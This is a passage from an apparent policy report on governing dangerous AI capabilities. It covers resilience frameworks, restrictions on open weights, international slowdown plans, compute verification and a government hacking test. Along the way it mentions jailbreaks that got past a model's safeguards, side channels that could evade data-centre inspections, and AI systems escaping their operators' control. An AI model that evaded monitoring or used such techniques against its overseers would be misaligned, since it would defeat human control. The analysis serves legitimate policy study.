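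Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying releases, which makes it end later, or by forecasting better, which makes it start sooner. Anthropic delayed a release by months and Z.ai by two weeks. Some AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

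Because open-weight models are only months behind, a warning one year before the first dangerous model would give defenders more extra time than Glasswing did, without withholding a useful model from anyone. But someone has to believe the forecast enough to spend money on preparing, and the patch gap was still open after two years of warnings about AI and software flaws. Forecasts also cover only the dangers someone has thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies the difficulty of preparing for unknown incidents as the challenge for this line of work.

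Toner acknowledges that her plan could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. Even a single threat could develop faster than the defences if infrastructure operators proved very hard to reform. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer in which to adapt. She does not offer the plan as a solution to loss of control over AI.

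### Interrupting an attack at each step

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to serious damage into five steps and look for ways to interrupt each one. Measures at the first two steps change what models can do or who can use them. The rest are adaptation, which reduces the expected harm while taking the spread of the capability as given. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, the steps would look like this:

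| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model with strong hacking skills | Leaving out or weakening those skills |
| Diffusion | A terrorist group obtains the model | Gradual release, or access only through the company's servers |
| Use | The group turns the model on a grid operator | Avoidance: detecting intruders early, agreements to prosecute across borders |
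| Initial harm | The attack cuts the power | Defence: AI tools that find and repair flaws, warnings shared between operators |
| Impact | Hospitals fail, people die, businesses close | Remedy: backup power, rehearsed restarts, compensation |

The last three rows still apply if the group has downloaded an open-weight model that nobody can recall, and most of the measures in them would also help against an attack without AI. Even if avoidance, defence and remedy each stopped only half of the attacks that reached them, one attempt in eight would do serious damage. This assumes that they fail independently, which is optimistic, because a utility that is too short of staff to notice an intruder probably hasn't rehearsed a restart either. Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a way of finding options, and don't claim that any particular measure would work.

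Remedies also suit some harms much better than others, since engineers can restart a power grid but nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures the result and starts again. They call the capacity to keep doing this resilience. The cycle can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is in trouble where even a temporary failure does permanent damage. A society can learn from a failure only if it survives in good enough shape to try again, so protection against an engineered pandemic would have to be in place before the first attack.

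Bernardi and colleagues, unlike Toner, apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human oversight of high-stakes decisions and having government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. Removal works only while people still have the power to do it.

### Measuring how ready a country is

A government that relies on preparation needs to know how prepared it is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring three things for each risk:

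- Vulnerability means the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or an overstretched health system.
- Coping capacity means what a country can call on straight after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles.
- Adaptive capacity means longer-term measures, such as training security staff or screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

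A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological attacks, pointed to possible weaknesses in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and government cyber security. But the trial could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because it had no definition of "enough" and no comparable scores for other countries. It also found no cyber security index with usable detail, and it left out loss of control because nobody had yet defined it in a way that allowed such an assessment.

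So the framework can help a government decide where to spend money, but it can't yet show that a society is ready for a particular model. Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could adjust their safeguards to each country's resilience. This would work for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make a download safer in the least prepared countries.

### Why governments prefer restrictions

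In May 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI creates risks even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action.

Kapoor and Narayanan use three features to judge how extraordinary an intervention is. The first is that it responds to predicted harm instead of demonstrated harm. The second is that it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse. The third is that it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations, executive orders or similar powers. They don't rule such measures out, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification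 they want. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and consider export controls on chips modest.

The US government's order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two models had all three features. Officials feared attacks that had not happened, the order burdened a company and its customers, and the executive branch acted alone. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, according to Lawfare.

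The first two features also apply to some measures that Kapoor and Narayanan support. Compulsory screening of DNA orders, for example, would act before any harm occurred and impose costs on suppliers who have done nothing wrong. The case for screening is that it costs little and doesn't interfere with most research, which is a judgement about how burdensome it is. Their three features help to identify that burden, but they don't distinguish preparation from restriction.

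Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, which is hard to do without, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. To contain a capability, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then even paid access to closed ones. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat all of these controls, and the damage would be worse in a country that had neglected its other defences.

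They also point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so the episode is weak evidence about a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

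Spreading defences across society makes them less brittle only if one defence can work when another fails. Disease monitoring, for example, can catch an outbreak that DNA screening failed to prevent. But if 95% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can still look for one that doesn't. A few suppliers can therefore undermine screening, much as one developer can undermine a ban on open weights by ignoring it.

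Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it is hard to organise. It takes legislation, money, cooperation between agencies, early warning systems and help for many local bodies. They think the US federal government is bad at this after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions. A restriction, by contrast, needs only an executive decision, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

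This diagnosis is also the best argument against Kapoor and Narayanan's plan. A government that can't coordinate its own agencies in ordinary times probably won't have thousands of hospitals and utilities ready in the few months before an open-weight model arrives. They reply that better policymaking would help with every later technology too, which is a good reason to start the reform but doesn't make it any faster.

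They consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies the most exposed institutions, and these often have little money or expertise for security. They propose using AI to test these organisations' systems and paying outside experts who find flaws in them, though others would have to fund most of this work. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that "resilience" can become an empty buzzword that passes responsibility to whoever is downstream. They adapt Gandhi and colleagues' framework to judge what companies that deploy AI contribute to resilience, for instance by giving customers monitoring tools that show when a system needs human intervention.

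### Wide access as protection

Some people go further and regard the spread of capable models as part of the defence. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that they are "providing balance" between attackers and defenders. In autumn 2026 he wrote that if Mythos had been released with open weights by accident, "the world would have been more or less fine". A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed Black October, followed a few weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software, and thinks "fine" understates that change for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period.

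Older security tools give this view some support. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. These programs helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Attackers briefly had the advantage in the early years of internet worms, but companies responded with better software and faster repairs, and nobody restricted access to computers.

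The political argument is about who controls the technology. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while doing little about the weaknesses that make cyberattacks so dangerous. Bernardi and colleagues also list wider distribution of decision-making power as a benefit of open models. In the June shutdown, for example, a decision in Washington meant that everyone who relied on Anthropic's two models for defence lost them at once, whereas a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept it.

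But Glasswing showed that a company can give a model to some defenders without giving it to attackers. The only additional defenders helped by publishing the weights are those without such access, such as small companies and volunteers who maintain free software, while publication helps every attacker. Fasano and colleagues, whose employer competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, though they accept that it also helps defenders. A free download is little use to a hospital with nobody to run it. The imbalance is greater in biology, because a defender with the same model as the attacker still has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

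Publishing a model does not equalise power either. A government with 100,000 advanced chips can run far more copies of it than a charity with eight. Publication does reliably prevent one owner from cutting off everyone else's access, whether open models make cyberattacks more or less common.

### Preparation and the five questions

Preparation mostly controls things outside AI, such as DNA orders, software updates and backup power. It relies largely on familiar means, including safety standards, public spending and emergency drills. Like a ban on dangerous models, it targets a fixed capability, but it tries to make it less harmful instead of rarer.

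Preparation is in some ways easier to enforce than restriction, because health agencies and utility regulators already have authority over many of the organisations that need to act, and a country can protect its own grid without China's consent. Protecting against pathogens is harder, because a DNA supplier or an outbreak in one country can endanger all the others.

Organisations have some reason to comply because they want to avoid attacks. But much of the benefit goes to other people, as when a well-protected hospital treats patients from one that has shut down, so each organisation tends to spend too little. Governments therefore have to pay for the work or require it. The research organisation RAND argues that this is in their own interest, because the ability to manage AI risks may become increasingly important in competition between countries.

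Some protective measures last longer than others. A backup generator works just as well when the attacker has a better model, and a stockpile of masks is useful against a pathogen that nobody predicted. But software defences have to be updated each time models get much better at hacking. If a company takes a year to prepare for what GLM-5.3 can do, attackers will already be able to download a stronger model by the time it finishes.

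## The case for slowing development by international agreement

One argument for slowing AI development by agreement between governments is that it would give defenders more time to update their software, which they have to do each time AI gets better at hacking. The main argument is that some systems may be so dangerous that neither restriction nor preparation would help once many people had them. If so, governments have to agree not to build such systems while none exist.

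*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters that governments act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Governments can now stop dangerous development by monitoring the sites with enough chips to train a frontier model. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments also have to control its use, which takes far more intrusive measures. If the developer has also published the weights, governments would have to monitor every computer able to run the model.

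Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. They worry most about loss of control, where a single system anywhere could be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will produce at least one technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. The case for an agreement to prevent misuse depends on this judgement. If defenders could eventually cope with every new capability, a short restriction and an early warning would be enough, and much less burdensome.

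### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which is directed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It presents a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, of what Kokotajlo and his co-authors think governments should do. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

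The aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can check them. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who wrote part of the scenario, sets out how the deal would work:

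1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The governments order them to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to check.
2. They compile a register of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
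3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on the capability of new models, and both countries raise it at the same time and at the same rate.

Companies would keep training models below the ceiling and selling access to them worldwide. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. Companies would keep these systems in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems would monitor them. The systems would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and nobody would build superintelligence until that work had succeeded. Even with this slowdown, Kokotajlo's group expects the economy to double about once a year, and only 8% of Americans to have jobs by 2036–37.

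Kokotajlo also wants the progress to be reversible. The world's stock of compute would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race might start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as the old one. He therefore wants governments to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. To make this easier, the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that valuable and deliberately vulnerable sites invite pre-emptive attack or destruction in a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests.

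### Why China might agree, and for how long

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think China would have two reasons to accept the deal. Its leaders would share American fears about the speed of change and the risk of catastrophe, and because China is losing the race, a shared limit would turn a likely defeat into a tie. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth signing even for a government that expects its rival to cheat whenever it can.

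Friedman replies that the terms that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to grant. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A better understanding of the danger might not change China's position either, because the Communist Party could understand it and still prefer weaker AI under its own control.

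The seriousness of this obstacle depends on what each government thinks it would win. Kokotajlo argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it could well turn on the country that owns it. An American president who believed that would see little loss in giving up the lead, but one who expected the lead to bring lasting military dominance would see a great loss. Kokotajlo's group thinks something like Plan A is unlikely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5–20%, and Friedman puts the individual authors' estimates at 3–15%. Even under the plan, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

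The group also expects the deal to last only a decade or two. Agreements between rivals break down, as the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty did. Friedman cites the group's own estimate of a 48% chance that this one would collapse or stop working properly within ten years. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous system, and inspectors can't watch every university. A hidden project might also catch up. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI could help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The plan therefore depends on finishing the alignment research while the deal holds. Kokotajlo isn't sure a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if people had to do the research without AI.

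### A stricter draft

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3.2 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, so the treaty would ban another run of that size.

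Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. It also fits the limits on training. At an optimistic but realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Within 120 days, each country would register its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, so they know their limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce.

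The draft also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or help people evade inspection. According to earlier work that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, the smallest cluster worth inspecting would shrink at the same rate until home computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Inspectors could interview a group that small, and whistleblowers would be protected.

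The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, and countries that stayed out would struggle to buy AI chips. If a state kept trying to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rivals, except that members would promise in advance not to treat them as aggression. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large clusters.

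No government is ready to sign this, so Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. Binding limits would follow once they had tested inspection methods on each other. Friedman, who rejects Plan A's sudden grand bargain, recommends a similar start, with mutual notifications and limited access to declared civilian sites.

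Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. To someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, the drawbacks of a halt lasting decades would seem to far outweigh the benefits.

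### Checking what the chips are doing

To verify that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, inspectors need to know both how many chips each party has and what those chips are doing, preferably without learning the owner's secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design based on network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. The owner of a data centre commits to a record of its work by handing over a digital fingerprint of the record, so that any later change would show. Inspectors then pick parts of the record at random and repeat those computations on separate machines with no outside connection. If the results differ, the owner was running something else.

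Random checks are good at catching sustained cheating. If 1% of the entries are false and inspectors check 300 entries at random, they have about a 5% chance of missing every false one. But the checks work only if the taps capture nearly all the traffic. An owner could try to move data through a side channel, such as tiny variations in power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* examines whether inspectors could block enough of these channels to make detection likely.

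Cost is a minor problem. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost. Tapping the much heavier traffic between servers is harder and would probably have to be phased in. Kokotajlo expects the whole system to cost a few billion dollars at first and then 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

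Readiness is a bigger problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology needs one or two years of work. Friedman reports that, by the group's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and side channels is behind schedule or hasn't begun. If a crisis made both governments willing to sign next month, they would have to rely at first on inspectors living beside the machines, or switch many of them off.

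### The chips nobody finds

Plan A's inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and better methods would let people do more with those chips every year. A simple illustration, separate from the group's own model, shows how long this might take to matter. Suppose the hidden stock doesn't grow and a dangerous project needs as much compute as all of today's chips supply. The hidden chips supply 1.5% of that, so the compute needed must fall 67-fold before they are enough. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes ln 67 ÷ ln *g* years.

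| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1.5% of chips hidden | 0.75% hidden | 1.5% hidden, but the project needs only a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.73-fold (half the pace) | 7.6 years | 8.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 10.4 years | 12.1 years | 4.7 years |

Finding half of the missing chips adds less than two years in any of these cases, while slowing research progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year adds more than six. Better inspection therefore can't make up for research that continues at full speed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. Another sudden advance of that size would cut the 10.4 years by almost five.

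Kokotajlo's group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. That is close to the slowest case in the table, but the two figures measure different things. In Plan A, regulators deliberately hold back new methods, and the hidden project competes with open projects that have far more chips, so Kokotajlo expects it to fall behind. The hidden project's chips would also wear out. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that most chips fail after about five years of use.

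This offers some reassurance to a government that fears domination by its rival, but less about loss of control, because a system doesn't have to be the most capable in the world to escape its operators. Scher and colleagues are right to assess that danger by the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. At the speed they assume, 100,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours.

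### Calls from the industry to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

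Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, which continue to advance the frontier.

By September, some of the signatories wanted to slow down soon. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

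David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, answered that companies worried about their own speed should slow down without asking for anything in return. He wants product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability gives a company good reason to prevent harms it could afford to pay for, but it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns or leave nobody able to sue.

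In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for American legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

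Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. Karpf (2026) favours regulation, but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's best answer is that Anthropic has taken on some of the burden itself by delaying training, which he disclosed according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay partly meets Sacks's challenge to slow down without permission, but it doesn't show that a company could keep holding back while its rivals carried on.

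The accusation of regulatory capture is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether slowing down would reduce the risk. It also applies poorly to the international proposals, because Plan A would let other companies and countries catch up, and Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid the leading companies' main activity.

Amodei's waiting period is short by comparison, adding six to nine months over three generations of models. Kokotajlo finds it absurd to expect anyone to solve alignment in three months, although a wait might still give evaluators time to notice a fault. A delay by the United States alone also lets others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months. Kokotajlo is more optimistic, because he thinks Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress and would slow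 with it. He now favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules. A Chinese company could get close to the frontier by imitation, but once it caught up it would have to decide for itself whether to go further.

### Research, secrets and power

One critic in the discussion of Plan A argues that limits on giant data centres won't protect anyone if researchers remain free to find and publish a much more efficient way to build AI. Kokotajlo's group replies that the plan would slow such research because companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train models, so a discovery would give them less of an advantage over competitors. But publication would also give each discovery to any hidden project. Another participant reports that one of the plan's authors has conceded that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

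A different critic doubts that regulators can. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method that its own regulator has approved. European and American companies have probably copied the method by the time an understaffed American agency raises the matter with the Indian regulator, and nobody objects because the models seem only a little smoother to use. When tests later hint that the models have become more inclined to scheme, the agency takes another month to alert the president, who has to show other leaders that he would go to war over it before they reach an agreement. The critic thinks such a system would slow progress by a factor of two at most, which is the middle row of the table above. He would rather dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which he thinks would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The AI Futures Project concedes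 that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a hidden project would then have no strong competitors.

The research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues deals with the problem more directly, but it would mean policing what scientists study and publish. Kokotajlo warns that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe.

An inspector who can tell that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn about military work or valuable business methods. Taps and sealed analysis rooms would limit what leaks, but Friedman notes that each side must still trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Plan A removes part of this problem by making AI research public, but military secrets would still be at risk, and the leading companies would lose much of their advantage.

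The last objection is that the regime could entrench whoever runs it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China alone would initially govern the agreement and could amend it without anyone else's consent. Their governments would also gain new powers to monitor computing and researchers at home. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That answer works if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, governments would gain these powers decades before the danger that justified them. Plan A offers other countries data centres and a share of the wealth for joining, but gives them little say. Friedman adds that AI could strengthen the Chinese party-state at home even if no country dominated the world.

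### What an agreement could hold, and for how long

The five questions separate the international plans from Amodei's domestic one.

| Question | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' draft | Amodei's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | Chips and the capability of new models | Chips, training and research | Training at American frontier companies |
| By what means? | Licences, inspected data centres, a shared ceiling | Limits on computation, a register, inspections, interviews | Risk assessments, outside tests, a waiting period |
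| Who enforces it? | Each government at home, with the others watching | The United States and China, by force if necessary | The US government |
| Why comply? | Fear of catastrophe and, for China, a tie | Fear of extinction, sanctions or attack | Legal duty |
| How long does it hold? | A decade or two | No end date, but only while research stays limited | Until foreign developers catch up |

Plan A has a frontier target, a ceiling on capability that rises over time, so inspectors mostly have to watch whoever is near it. Scher and colleagues propose a fixed-capability target. They want to hold capability at one level for as long as necessary, which is why they need to restrict research as well as chips.

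Both plans handle enforcement better than a national ban on open weights does, because they would also bind Chinese developers. They handle compliance less well, because each government would have to believe that the danger is real and that its rival believes it too. A threat of sanctions or air strikes may deter a small country, but it is much less credible between the United States and China.

Neither plan would recall a model that people have already downloaded. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, owners of existing models could keep running them, and its rules on training would not cover better prompts or software tools that make an old model more dangerous. An agreement would therefore protect people only from capabilities that nobody had published when it took effect. If negotiations took three years and open-weight models stayed less than a year behind, the models left in circulation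 would be about as capable as the best closed models will be more than two years from now.

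## Whether defences can keep pace with widely available AI

Models that have already been published would stay in circulation even under an international agreement, so defences matter whichever plan governments choose. Whether defences can keep pace depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers and defenders each gain from the same technology. The balance in hacking is a poor guide to the balance in biological weapons, and neither is a good guide to how well defences would work against AI systems that escape their operators' control.

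### What decides who gains more

Defenders gain most when they can use a capability before attackers have it, as Glasswing's partners did, but the head start helps little if they don't fix the flaws they find.

Narrowing the patch gap may not be enough either, because attackers are getting faster too. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a hospital installed updates within 20 days, before an attack was ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital halves its own to 10, the hospital is exposed for 8 days with each update. AI speeds up the technical work on both sides, but the hospital still has to test the update and find a time when it can switch the system off.

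Much also depends on whether one failure is enough for disaster. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 100 attempts and about 63% over 1,000. A bank can tolerate that because it can repay a customer, but the same failure rate would be terrible for a defence against engineered pandemics. If AI made attempts ten times cheaper, attackers could make many more of them, which could cancel out a large improvement in the defence.

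### The December 2026 hacking test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of what AI can do for an attacker. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range. AISI did not deliberately build a way in, and gave it stronger security than "The Last Ones", which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, in April.

The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network separates office, management and research systems, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs software that blocks suspicious programs. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login. AISI told it only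 its goal, which was to obtain the scrambled password of the research systems' administrator. That password would give it control of those systems.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated infrastructure fault stopping the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

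Several conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services.

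Nobody was watching for intruders either, which may be more realistic than it sounds. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) staged break-ins at two critical infrastructure organisations and gained deep access to both. Only one detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). This is a tiny sample, but it shows that such intrusions can be either detected or missed.

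Other features of the range may have made the models' task harder than a real attack. The range had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, and AISI notes that better software tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. The test shows that a model can take over a fairly well-secured, unmonitored network for less than the price of a cheap phone, but not how often the same model would succeed against trained staff trying to remove it.

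The disabled safeguards matter less for open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards themselves. If those models keep trailing by four to seven months on cyber tasks, anyone will be able to download this capability by about the middle of 2027.

### The defensive record in 2026

Defenders have similar tools, and in 2026 they used them to find flaws at an unprecedented rate. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. Some of the growth is also administrative, because more organisations can now issue vulnerability records, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard for software vulnerabilities. People are finding and reporting many more flaws, but a published record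 doesn't mean that users have installed a fix.

VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Because the total has doubled, attackers are now using about twice as many flaws. Other counts have risen less steeply. CISA had added 324 flaws to its list of those known to be under attack by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Google counted 141 in the first eight months of the year and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because the administrative change inflated only the number published. The 1.4% is therefore weak evidence that defenders are keeping pace, and the rising number of exploited flaws is a better guide to the work they face.

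Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. Attackers may not yet have exploited many of the flaws published in the autumn.

*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 security advisories, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415. The release shows that a rich company can repair software on an enormous scale when AI helps to find the faults. But Cisco Talos published this count on the day of the release, so it covers only attacks that came before the fixes. It doesn't include later attacks by people who studied the fixes to find the flaws and then targeted customers who were slow to install them.

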